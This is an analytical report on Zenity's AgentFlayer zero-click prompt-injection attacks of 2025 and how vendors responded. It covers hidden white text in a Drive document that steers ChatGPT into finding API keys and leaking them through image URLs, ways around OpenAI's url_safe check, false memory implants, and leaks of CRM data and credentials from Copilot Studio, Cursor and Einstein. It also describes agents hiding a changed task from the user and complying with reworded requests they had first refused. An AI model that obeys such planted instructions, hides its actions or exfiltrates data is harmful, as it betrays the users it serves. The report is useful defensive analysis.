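# AgentFlayer: Zenity Labs' zero-click attack on ChatGPT Connectors (Black Hat 2025)

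## How a shared document made ChatGPT leak keys from Google Drive

The Israeli security company Zenity used the name AgentFlayer for a set of attacks on six AI products that businesses use, including ChatGPT. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a threat researcher there, presented the attacks on 6 August 2025 at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. Their talk was titled "AI Enterprise Compromise: 0Click Exploit Methods". They showed that a document with hidden text could make ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive for API keys, which work much like passwords for software, and send them to an attacker.

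Zenity (2025) announced the findings in a press release that day and called the attacks "0click", or zero-click. The company uses the term for attacks in which the victim makes no avoidable mistake, but other researchers define it differently. The release also advertises Zenity's own platform for securing AI agents (AI systems that use tools to act on a user's behalf), so its stronger adjectives warrant some skepticism. The account of how the ChatGPT attack works is better supported, because *AgentFlayer*, from the company's research arm, Zenity Labs, describes it step by step, including a first attempt that failed.

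### What ChatGPT could reach

The attack depended on Connectors, the ChatGPT feature that lets it search and read a user's accounts in other services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company added services one or two at a time in May 2025, then opened a beta on 4 June that covered Google Drive, Gmail, SharePoint, Dropbox, GitHub and several more. At that point the beta worked within deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT compiles a long report with citations. On 24 June, Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK also got Drive search in ordinary conversations. OpenAI began listing connectors as "apps" in December 2025. According to its current help page, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users manage them in their settings under Plugins. A plugin is a package that can include one or more apps.

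An employee can ask ChatGPT a question about company policy and get an answer from the company's own manuals without knowing which folder they are in. To do this, ChatGPT needs standing permission to search everything the employee can open, and in many people's Drives that includes files they would rather not have there.

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the customer it is working for. Services generally accept a key from whoever presents it, so a thief can read the owner's data or run up the owner's bill until somebody cancels the key. Developers paste keys into ordinary documents even though security teams tell them not to. Keys are also short, which mattered because the attack could send only a small amount of data out of ChatGPT.

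ChatGPT had permission to search Drive, and it would do so on a stranger's orders because of how language models take in text. OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of an attached file and the results of a Drive search all reach the model as one continuous stream. Because of its training, the model tends to obey some parts of the stream and treat others as material to work on, but nothing in the format enforces the distinction. If a document contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, gives documents and websites as typical places to plant them.

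Rebecca Lynch, a security researcher at Nvidia, made the same point at Black Hat on the day of Zenity's talk. SC Media's *Black Hat: Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s* (2025) reports that she compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The comparison is only partly apt, because programmers found a technical fix for SQL injection. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart and trace where each piece of input ends up. Three weeks before the talk, in *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* (2025), Bargury wrote that "instructions are data" and argued that nobody can do that tracing inside a language model. An observer can see that the model fetched a document and then ran a search, but not whether the document caused the search.

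### From the document to the attacker's log

ChatGPT first has to read the attacker's document, and published accounts differ on how the document gets there. In Zenity Labs' write-up, the victim uploads it. People often give ChatGPT files from elsewhere, usually to get a summary, and the attacker waits for someone to do this with the poisoned file. A malicious employee would be more likely to succeed, since he could plant the malicious text in documents that his colleagues already trust.

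SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes a more targeted version, in which the attacker needs only the victim's email address to share the file through Google Drive, and the victim later tells ChatGPT to process it. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the victim doesn't even have to select the file. Once it is in the Drive, a request to summarise "my last meeting with Sam" could trigger the attack, presumably because ChatGPT would search for notes on the meeting and find the attacker's document.

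Zenity's press release uses another wording, "email-triggered prompt injection", which suggests a message in the victim's inbox. The phrase probably refers to the victim's email address, which the attacker needs in order to share the document. Bargury's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a written summary of the talk, lists knowing that address as the only requirement, and SC Media's reporter, who attended, wrote that the malicious prompts came from Google Drive. The dates also support this reading, because OpenAI began to let ChatGPT read Gmail in ordinary conversations on 12 August, six days after the talk. Until then, ChatGPT could read Gmail only in deep research.

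How worried a person should be depends partly on whether the attacker can share the file with them or has to rely on them uploading it. An attacker who can share the file can choose the victim, while one who relies on uploads can only reach whoever happens to upload it. Either way, the user still has to ask ChatGPT for something. Fortune's *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (2025) reported that the attack took no clicks or downloads. That is accurate from the moment ChatGPT opens the file, but it explains little about how the file came to be opened.

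The instructions were in white type one pixel high. A person reading the document would see an ordinary page with some blank space. ChatGPT works from the text of the file, where colour and size make no difference, so it could read the hidden passage as easily as the rest.

The user now asks for a summary. The hidden passage begins with lines that imitate the markers a computer might put at the end of a document, apparently so that what follows looks like a new message rather than part of the file. It then cancels the user's task by claiming that the request for a summary was a mistake and that something else is needed. A cover story follows, written in the first person as if by the user, about a developer who is facing a deadline, with the keys somewhere in the Drive and colleagues waiting.

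Zenity Labs notes that ChatGPT is reluctant to go after sensitive information, so it might well have refused to search for credentials without a reason. The story made the search plausible by presenting it as a request from a developer who wanted his own keys from his own Drive. ChatGPT had no independent way to check that the user had written the request.

Under the remaining instructions, ChatGPT is to search the connected Drive, not the current document, put any keys it finds into the web address of an image, and show that image in its reply. Some formatting rules make sure that the address works as an image instead of appearing as text. ChatGPT is also to keep the answer short, not mention the change of task or the search, and end with a friendly remark.

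### The image as a way out

At this stage the keys are in ChatGPT's reply on the victim's screen, but the attacker doesn't have them yet. To get them, the attacker needs an exfiltration channel, meaning any route that can carry data out of the system to the attacker. In this attack, the channel was the loading of an image.

ChatGPT writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A Markdown image consists of a caption and a web address. When one appears in a reply, the user's browser or app immediately fetches the picture at that address and displays it, without a click. The address can also carry extra information after the file name, as a search page's address does when it includes the search terms. The server that holds the picture receives the entire address, so if the extra information is an API key, the server's owner gets the key.

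ChatGPT only has to write a line of text, and the victim's device sends the data, so ChatGPT never has to contact the attacker itself. In the talk's abstract, Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), the speakers summarize the method as "Exfil? Just render an image." Zenity Labs credits Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had shown the same channel in ChatGPT in 2024 in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger said then that the technique was not new.

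The researchers' first attempt failed because OpenAI also knew about this technique and had added a check named url_safe in December 2023. Before ChatGPT's interface loads an image, it submits the address to this check, and it loads the image only if the address passes. The researchers had pointed the image at Beeceptor, a service that developers use to set up test addresses and inspect what arrives there. The Beeceptor address did not pass, so when they uploaded the document and asked for a summary, no image appeared and no keys arrived.

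So the researchers moved the picture to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, and changed the address in the hidden text to match. This time the image loaded, because OpenAI trusted Microsoft's domain. Azure hosts many harmless pictures, but anyone can rent space there, so OpenAI could not tell from the domain who controlled the file. Other researchers had reported this weakness before. Microsoft also offers its customers Log Analytics, a tool that records every request for a stored file, including any extra information in the address. The attacker can read the keys in that log.

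Bargury's July post described url_safe as a way to ensure that an image address came from the user and that ChatGPT had not composed it on the fly. In the demonstration, the base address came from the uploaded document, but ChatGPT added the keys to it, which is the kind of composing the check was supposed to catch. The failure therefore looks more serious than a gap in a list of bad websites. Either the check approved the address based on the host name alone, or it did not examine the rest of the address closely enough.

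### Whose permission each step used

Each step of the attack used a permission that somebody had granted for a sensible reason, without anyone guessing a password or bypassing access controls.

| Step | Permission it relied on |
|---|---|
| The document reaches the victim | The victim's freedom to upload files, or Google Drive's function for sharing a file with an email address |
| ChatGPT reads the hidden text | The victim's request, which calls for reading the document |
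| ChatGPT searches Google Drive | The access that the victim gave when connecting the account |
| ChatGPT writes the image address | Its general ability to include pictures in replies |
| The victim's device requests the image | Ordinary web access, after approval by url_safe |
| The attacker reads the keys | The attacker's own Azure account |

When OpenAI launched the Drive integration for businesses, it said that ChatGPT would respect an organisation's existing access controls and see only documents it was authorised to view, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025). Its public announcement, which ForkLog (2025) quotes, referred to "existing user-level permissions". Both statements stayed true throughout the attack. An application that the victim had connected searched Google Drive on the victim's behalf for files the victim could open,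 and Drive responded correctly. Access controls establish whose authority a request carries, but they don't check what prompted it, which here was a stranger's document. Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

The attacker had one chance to give ChatGPT instructions, and received only what fitted into an image address. They could not log in to the victim's ChatGPT or Google account, so "full account takeover", the phrase in Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025), is a misleading description of the key theft.

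The Decoder reports that the method could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, as one would expect given the limited length of web addresses. This limit matters a good deal to a thief who wants a merger contract, but hardly at all to one who wants API keys. A stolen key may also open a service that holds far more data than the Drive did.

The demonstration has other limits. The researchers ran it on an account that they used for the purpose, and Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the company's overview page, calls it an "attack simulation". Zenity Labs doesn't say how often the attack worked or which model was behind ChatGPT at the time. Since a language model can respond differently to the same text, one successful run shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Zenity Labs also writes that an attacker could target GitHub, SharePoint or any other connected service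 in the same way. This is very likely right, since nothing in the chain is specific to Google Drive, but Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack only on Drive.

The number of people at risk was also smaller than the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users mentioned in Zenity's press release. According to Bargury's own summary, only people who used ChatGPT with the Google Drive connector were vulnerable. The connector was two months old, and many individual subscribers in Europe could not yet use it. OpenAI has since blocked the particular injection that Zenity used.

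### False memories

Bargury and Sharbat also used their access to plant entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over from one conversation to the next. Rehberger's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* gives a person's name, age and tastes as examples. ChatGPT saves these notes by calling a tool during a conversation, so an attacker who can steer a single reply can try to make it save a note they chose. A false or hostile note planted this way is called a memory implant, and it affects later conversations.

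*Pwn the Enterprise* lists two demonstrations. In one, the victim asks ChatGPT for a code snippet, and the implant makes it recommend a malicious library, a package of ready-made code that the attacker controls. A developer who installs the package runs the attacker's code on their own machine. In the other, the implant makes ChatGPT persuade the victim to do something foolish.

The year before, Rehberger had planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to send out the conversation through image addresses. Because the instruction was in memory, ChatGPT kept leaking the user's messages in every new chat. Zenity's two implants work without image addresses, so checking those addresses does not stop them. They harm the victim through on-screen advice from an assistant the victim has reason to trust.

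Bargury's July post includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, refused to follow instructions in a Google Drive document to save a malicious memory. He offered this as evidence that training a model to refuse has some value. In August he showed implants that worked, which is consistent with the earlier refusal because a model that refuses one wording of an instruction may still follow another.

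Bargury claims that the attacker gains "full control" over the victim's ChatGPT, in the current conversation and any future one, but the demonstrations support a weaker claim. An implant is text that ChatGPT takes into account in later conversations, and ChatGPT may follow it closely, loosely or not at all, depending on what the user asks. The implant remains even if the victim finds the poisoned document and deletes it from Google Drive, and the victim has to know to look for it in ChatGPT's memory settings.

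## What "zero-click" means, tested on the six products Zenity attacked

Zenity called the ChatGPT attack zero-click, although nothing happened until the victim asked ChatGPT for something. Whether the label is fair depends on what the term means. In phone security, it implies two things that occur together on a phone.

Beer and Groß (2021), two researchers at Google's Project Zero, analyzed an iPhone attack by NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments. Earlier attacks were one-click exploits, which worked only if the target clicked a link in a text message. The newer attack needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. The phone processed a malicious file after the message arrived but before it displayed anything, so the target didn't have to do anything. Beer and Groß add that the target could not have prevented the attack except by not using a device.

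An attack on an AI assistant can depend on something the user does and still be one they can't realistically prevent. Someone who asks for a summary of a document is using the product as intended, and nobody checks every file for white text one pixel high. Bargury's definition in *Pwn the Enterprise* depends only on whether the user can prevent the attack. An attack is "0click" if the user can do nothing tangible to protect themselves, and "1click" if the user has to perform one ill-advised action, such as clicking a link.

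That definition is defensible, but Zenity doesn't use it consistently. Zenity's (2025) press release said the attacks worked "without requiring any user action". The Zenity Labs overview page defines 0click as "no user interaction", but then says that attackers needed no user action "in several scenarios", which implies that other scenarios did require it. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* shows Zenity still using the term at Black Hat in August 2026.

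Other researchers define "zero-click" differently. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, which describes a later set of attacks on ChatGPT, calls an attack "zero-click" when a malicious email sits in the inbox until the user asks ChatGPT something about their Gmail, and "one-click" when the user gives ChatGPT a poisoned file. By that standard, Zenity's attack would be one-click if the victim uploaded the document, but probably zero-click if ChatGPT found a shared copy while searching Drive. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, consider only how the data leaves. They call an attack one-click if the user must click a link to send the data out, and zero-click if an image that loads automatically sends it.

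CVSS, the security industry's system for rating flaws, describes user involvement more precisely than the term "zero-click" does. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming*, earlier versions recorded only whether an attack needed a person to do something. Version 4 divides attacks that do into passive ones, which need something routine such as logging in, and active ones, which CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines as needing "specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the attacker's material. Asking an assistant a routine question looks passive, while uploading a stranger's file is arguably active.

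The difference determines who can stop the attack. A company can train its staff not to click on strange links, but it can't usefully train them not to ask their assistant about their email. If asking is enough to trigger an attack, the vendor or whoever configured the product has to stop it. If the attack doesn't need a user to do anything, the attacker can also choose when it happens and keep trying.

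### An agent that answers its own email

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it to handle customer requests. Zenity Labs built a simplified replica of that agent. Any email to a customer-service inbox triggers the replica, which looks up the customer in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customer records. It then finds the employee who handles the account and forwards the request to that person.

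The researchers, playing the attacker, wrote to the inbox. Their first emails told the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools, and it did. They then used those names to request the contents. Zenity Labs reports that the agent mailed back the whole list of account representatives, about ten rows in the replica, and then dozens of customer records from the CRM. No employee had done anything, so the attack was zero-click by either definition. The absence of a person helped the attacker stay hidden and also let him read each answer and write a better request.

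Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the findings sobering, although its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports. It also notes that Zenity worked on a replica, so McKinsey's own agent may have had protections that the replica lacked. Zenity claims that an attacker could take the "entire CRM", but the demonstration involved only dozens of records, though an attacker could presumably get more by sending more emails.

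No user could have prevented the theft, but the agent's builder could have made it much harder by limiting which addresses could trigger the agent. Zenity Labs recommends this, and Zenity calls the agent in its Black Hat demonstration "misconfigured" on a page promoting its product for Copilot Studio. But the limit is hard to apply to a customer-service inbox, which is meant to take mail from people the company doesn't know yet.

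### Attacks that wait for a question

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira is software that tracks work as tickets. Developers connect the two through an MCP (Model Context Protocol) server, a program that gives an AI model access to an outside tool or data source. Many companies automatically copy customers' support requests into Jira, so an outsider can put text into a ticket by emailing the support address. The attack begins when a developer asks Cursor for help with that ticket.

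In Zenity Labs' first test, Cursor refused to act on a ticket containing an open request for API keys. After the researcher reworded the ticket to avoid the term "API keys", Cursor found an access token in the project's code. It could then leak the token in a comment on the ticket or in a request to the attacker's website. In a second test, the researcher targeted dummy Amazon cloud credentials in a file stored elsewhere on his or her computer. Cursor refused several attempts, then complied with a disguised one, and a setting called External-File Protection didn't stop it from reading the file.

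The full attack needs auto-run, a mode in which Cursor acts without asking the developer to approve each step. Zenity Labs says many developers use it because approving everything is exhausting. But in the second test, the researcher had turned auto-run off "out of caution", and Cursor did not send the credentials. Because developers can take the same precaution, and Zenity Labs advises companies to disable auto-run by default, the Cursor attack arguably fails both Zenity's own definition of zero-click and the one used for phones.

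Salesforce Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's CRM, was a harder target. When Einstein looks up records, ordinary code puts them straight on the screen without the model reading them, which should make indirect prompt injection almost impossible. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a way around this. The records stay in the conversation, and the model reads them when the user asks a follow-up question.

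An outsider can add a support case to the CRM through a public web form or by email. The model sees only the case's subject line, which holds at most 255 characters, so the researchers spread their instructions over four cases. Einstein displays only the first three results, so the planted cases can stay hidden below them. When an employee asks for the open cases and then asks what the first one is about, Einstein overwrites the email addresses of the company's customer contacts. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a version in which the new addresses led to the attacker's domain and contained the old ones in coded form, so the attacker could see whom each message was meant for.

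Neither question is ill-advised, so the Einstein attack meets Zenity's definition of zero-click, though not the one used for phones. The attack works only if the company's administrator has already added an action that lets Einstein change records, which it can't do as delivered. Adding Salesforce's ready-made action takes two clicks.

### Attacks that need the victim to act on the answer

Zenity's press release lists all six products under the heading 0click, but *Pwn the Enterprise* labels two of the attacks 1click. In one, the attacker sends a user of Google's Gemini an email or calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the victim asks for a supplier's bank details, Gemini gives the attacker's instead, and the victim loses money only if they pay into that account.

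The other attack is on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The attacker emails the victim from an outside account. When the victim asks Copilot to summarise the inbox, it replies with a phishing link, which the victim still has to click. Zenity had shown attacks of this kind on Copilot the year before, and Bargury's point was that they still worked.

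Zenity's distinction between 0click and 1click is less clear than it looks. Paying a supplier using an account number your own assistant just looked up is hardly more reckless than uploading a stranger's file. Zenity's memory implants in ChatGPT also need the victim to act on bad advice, so they are 1click by the standard Zenity applies to Gemini. Only the theft of the API keys arguably counts as 0click.

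| Product | What someone on the victim's side does | What the agent does, and the loss | Does the victim do nothing at all? | Does the user lack any way to protect themselves? | Zenity's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Nothing | Emails customer records to the attacker | Yes | Yes, though the agent's builder has one | 0click |
| Cursor with Jira | Asks about a ticket, with auto-run on | Finds secret keys and sends them out | No | Doubtful, since the developer can turn auto-run off | 0click |
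| Salesforce Einstein | Asks for open cases, then about the first | Overwrites contact addresses, so customers' mail goes astray | No | Yes, though the administrator has one | 0click |
| ChatGPT (key theft) | Uploads a file and asks for a summary, or asks a question that leads to a shared file | Searches Google Drive and leaks API keys | No | Largely, if the file was shared; arguable for an upload | 0click |
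| Gemini | Asks for bank details, then pays | Gives the attacker's account; the victim loses the payment | No | No, the user can check the account number | 1click |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks for a summary of emails, then clicks | Passes on a phishing link; the loss depends on what the victim does there | No | No, the user can leave the link alone | 1click |

Only the Copilot Studio attack is zero-click in the sense that a phone-security researcher would recognise.

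### How many systems an attacker could reach

*Pwn the Enterprise* reports that Zenity used a tool called powerpwn to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. The press release puts the number at over 3,000 and adds that these agents "can reveal their internal tools". The two figures are consistent, but finding an agent is easier than getting it to describe its tools. Neither source reports how many of the agents Zenity tested or how many could reach customer records.

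Zenity reports "hundreds" of email addresses that automatically create Jira tickets and "hundreds" of web forms that create Salesforce cases. It found them by "Google dorking", which means using precise search terms to turn up pages that their owners may not have meant to advertise. An attacker can use these addresses and forms to get text into a company's system. The Jira attack then works only if a developer there has connected Cursor and asks about the ticket, and the Salesforce attack only if the company uses Einstein and has let it change records. These are therefore counts of reachable systems, not victims, and they could be too low because such searches find only what is publicly visible.

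### Whether it was the first

Bargury wrote that this was the first time anyone had seen a "full 0click compromise" of ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Salesforce Einstein. Ynetnews called the ChatGPT attack "a global first", and The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that it worked without the user opening a file or doing anything deliberate. But in Zenity Labs' post on the ChatGPT attack, the user uploads the file.

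The "global first" claim is wrong. Researchers at Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025, eight weeks before Zenity's talk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they claimed it was the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered.

EchoLeak began with an email that read like a request to its human recipient, so it got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot used the email and internal files and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed links written in a less common notation that puts the address at the end of the text. The address was for an image, so it loaded without a click. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but Aim Labs got around this with an approved Teams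 service that would fetch other addresses.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak zero-click even though the employee has to ask Copilot something. It closely resembles Zenity's ChatGPT attack, and both use a trusted Microsoft domain to get the image past the check. If Zenity's attack counts as zero-click, so does the earlier EchoLeak.

EchoLeak doesn't contradict Zenity's narrower claim, about ChatGPT alone, but Johann Rehberger's work casts doubt on it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 36 attacks and studies, lists his June 2023 report that a poisoned web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak data. Kai Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated something similar that February. Rehberger's 2024 memory attack targeted ChatGPT itself and began when the victim had ChatGPT read a web page. Under Zenity's definition, there is as strong a case for calling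 that attack zero-click as for one that begins with an uploaded document.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. That description also fits Zenity's key theft. Zenity may have been the first to steal keys from Google Drive through ChatGPT's Connectors, which is a real but narrow finding.

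### "Account takeover"

Ynetnews reported a "full account takeover" that gave the attacker access to existing and future conversations, and The Jerusalem Post also reported access to past and future ones. Bargury's own claim doesn't include past conversations, and none of the three ChatGPT demonstrations he lists involves reading them.

Rehberger's attack on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, published in November 2024, shows what the phrase normally means. Brodt and colleagues list it as a prompt that led to cross-site scripting and then to account takeover. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's code runs inside a web page where the victim is logged in. The code can often steal the token that identifies the user to the site, and with that token the attacker can use the victim's account.

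Zenity did not demonstrate an account takeover. Changing the ChatGPT password and signing out of every device is a sensible response to a takeover, but it would not undo Zenity's attack. The victim would need to cancel the stolen keys and delete the false memories.

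## What the vendors fixed and what they left open

*Pwn the Enterprise* marks the ChatGPT attack as fixed, with the qualification "injection we used no longer works". A vendor can mean three things by a fix. It can block the attacker's particular wording, though a rewritten version might still succeed. It can close the exfiltration channel, in which case ChatGPT may still follow the planted instructions and search the Drive but can't send the keys to the attacker. Or it can stop the model from following planted instructions at all, which would end these attacks whatever the wording or channel.

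Blocking specific wording gives the weakest protection, as Zenity showed on Cursor by rewording a request that had failed. Closing the channel through which data leaves still works if the attacker rewords the prompt, but it only prevents theft. It would not help a Gemini user who is given the wrong bank details, because that attack doesn't need to send data out.

### What each vendor said

SecurityWeek reported Zenity's claim that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT and Microsoft had patched Copilot Studio, but that vendors had marked the other weaknesses "won't fix". Several vendors gave a different account.

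| Product | Zenity's account, August 2025 | The vendor's account | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fixed; $1,111 bounty | OpenAI later published a stricter rule for loading links | Blocked the wording and, separately, narrowed the channel |
| Copilot Studio | Fixed; $8,000 bounty | Microsoft said the reported behaviour no longer worked | Blocked the wording |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ticket closed; last year's attacks still work | The same statement, if it covers this product | Unclear |
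| Salesforce Einstein | Ticket closed | Fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025 | Blocked this attack, by a method it did not describe |
| Gemini | Ticket closed | New layered defences "fix this type of issue" | Unclear, though Google claims more than blocked wording |
| Cursor | Ticket closed | A known issue; users should limit MCP servers | Nothing announced |

The conflict over Salesforce is the easiest to resolve. Salesforce told Zenity, in a reply that *Pwn the Enterprise* reprints, that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but that it gives no timelines and was closing the case. Salesforce closed the case without refusing to fix the problem, so "won't fix" was wrong on Zenity's own evidence. If Salesforce's date is right, the fix was in place almost four weeks before the talk, and Zenity may not have heard about it. Salesforce's statement covers only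 the reported attack, and the company called prompt injection a "complex and evolving area".

Google told SecurityWeek that it had "recently" deployed defences, a claim that is harder to judge. Bargury wrote that more than 90 days had passed since Zenity reported the Gemini attacks, and that every Gemini user was vulnerable. Both could be true if Zenity recorded the attacks before Google deployed its defences, but only retesting the same attacks could show whether the defences stop them. Google also said that attackers rarely use the technique in practice, which may be true but doesn't show that the defences work.

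Microsoft's statement matches Zenity's account of Copilot Studio. But Bargury wrote that the previous year's attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot "still work today". If Microsoft meant that product too, the two accounts conflict, unless the behaviour changed between Zenity's tests and Microsoft's reply.

The disagreement about Cursor is only over who should fix the problem. Cursor said that MCP servers connected to untrusted sources are a serious risk, and advised users to review each server and use only those that access trusted content. That advice rules out the Jira setup Zenity attacked, which takes in text from outsiders. Cursor also recommended a file in which developers list what the agent should not read. This could protect secrets inside a project, but in its second test Zenity targeted credentials stored elsewhere on the computer.

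### OpenAI's link check before Zenity

Johann Rehberger reported the image channel to OpenAI in early April 2023, more than two years before Zenity used it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and his emails had little effect. He also reported the same leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which added a Content-Security-Policy header in May 2023. The header lists the sites a page may load content from, and the browser enforces that list whatever the model writes.

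OpenAI waited until December 2023 to act, and chose a different design. It relied on a check called url_safe, but did not publish how it decided which addresses were safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside domains.

Rehberger tested the check as soon as he noticed it, one day after demonstrating the unfixed leak live on a consenting victim. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he describes trying 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d", and he could not work out why. He was still able to send out the word "hi", one letter per image. The check also ran only in the web version, which left the iPhone app open to the original attack.

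In October 2024 he reported several ways to bypass url_safe, including the Azure storage route that Zenity would later use. On 1 August 2025, five days before Zenity's talk, he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red, showing that the Azure route still worked and could be used to extract a user's recent chat history. He had asked OpenAI for an update several times over the previous month and received none. OpenAI therefore already knew about the bypass Zenity used and had had ten months to close it.

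Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* describes another gap. The url_safe check always accepted Bing addresses. Bing's search results link to Bing addresses that forward the browser to the listed site, so anyone whose page appears in Bing has a trusted address that leads to it. Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 10 December 2024, asked for an update six times by 4 March 2025, and published the advisory with the problem unresolved.

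Altering one of Bing's forwarding addresses breaks it, so an attacker can't add a stolen key to it. Tenable instead used a separate indexed page for each letter. In November 2025 Tenable reported that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5. It also inferred that the result of url_safe, OpenAI's check, depended on the domain, the subdomain, any extra information in the address and the conversation so far. If Tenable was right, the check could use more than the host name, which makes it odder that an Azure address with API keys attached passed.

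### From altered addresses to ready-made ones

OpenAI tightened the check around the time of Zenity's talk. Rehberger later wrote that changes made around August 2025 stopped the attacks shown at Black Hat and in his own posts that month. So OpenAI closed the Azure route and blocked Zenity's wording, although Bargury's list mentions only the wording.

Radware describes the new restriction as a ban on altering URLs. ChatGPT would open a URL exactly as given but refused to add anything to it, even when told to. This stops Zenity's method. Radware's ZombieAgent attack avoided the ban by supplying complete URLs that each stood for one character, so ChatGPT only had to choose which ones to open.

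In the main version of the attack, OpenAI's servers fetched the addresses, not the victim's browser, so a company monitoring its own network would have seen no request to the attacker's site. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced it within four days. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, nearly twelve weeks after the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) covered the findings when Radware published them on 8 January.

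On 28 January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a rule that ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that collects public web pages, as a search engine does, and it has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. The reasoning is that an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

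OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere, which Tenable had exploited, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

The date the rule took effect is less clear. Rehberger treats the rule as part of the August 2025 changes, but Radware's attack worked in late September. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed in December.

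### Why an exact match can still leak

Suppose a planted instruction has made ChatGPT find an API key, and ChatGPT then tries to load one of three addresses. The first is a company's public logo. The second is an image on trusted storage with the key attached to its address. The third is one of 36 ordinary pages that the attacker controls and the crawler recorded long ago.

| Address | Judged by domain | Judged by exact address |
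|---|---|---|
| A public logo on a well-known site | Loads, and reveals nothing about the key | Loads, and reveals nothing about the key |
| An image on trusted storage, with the key attached | Loads, and the attacker gets the whole key | Does not load automatically, because the crawler has never seen an address containing this key |
| One of 36 indexed pages | Loads if the domain is trusted, and leaks one character | Loads, and leaks one character |

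The exact-address rule blocks an image request with the key in its address, which is the attack Zenity demonstrated. It doesn't block a request for an indexed page, because that address contains no secret. The attacker can still learn information from which page ChatGPT requests. The rule can even be looser than a domain check here, since it accepts indexed pages on a site that no list of trusted domains would include.

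A choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A request for one of 36 pages carries about 5.2 bits, exactly enough for one letter or digit. A 40-character key made up of such characters contains about 207 bits and would take 40 requests, while Zenity's method needed one. To double what each request carries, the attacker has to square the number of pages, from 36 to 1,296.

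Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the rule. He thinks anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages. But leaking data in small pieces is less reliable, because requests can arrive out of order and a browser that has stored a page may not request it again. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of a local test agent, found that splitting a secret over several requests could evade checks that look at each request alone, but cut the rate of successful leaks by 73%.

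Rehberger suggests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session. An attacker with 36 pages could then use each page only once, which would limit the message to about 140 bits, or roughly 27 characters. An attacker with more pages could still send more.

Anthropic went further in fixing a comparable leak in its assistant, Claude. Willison (2026) describes how researchers used Claude's web-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. This prevents Claude from choosing among an attacker's links, but also from following useful ones.

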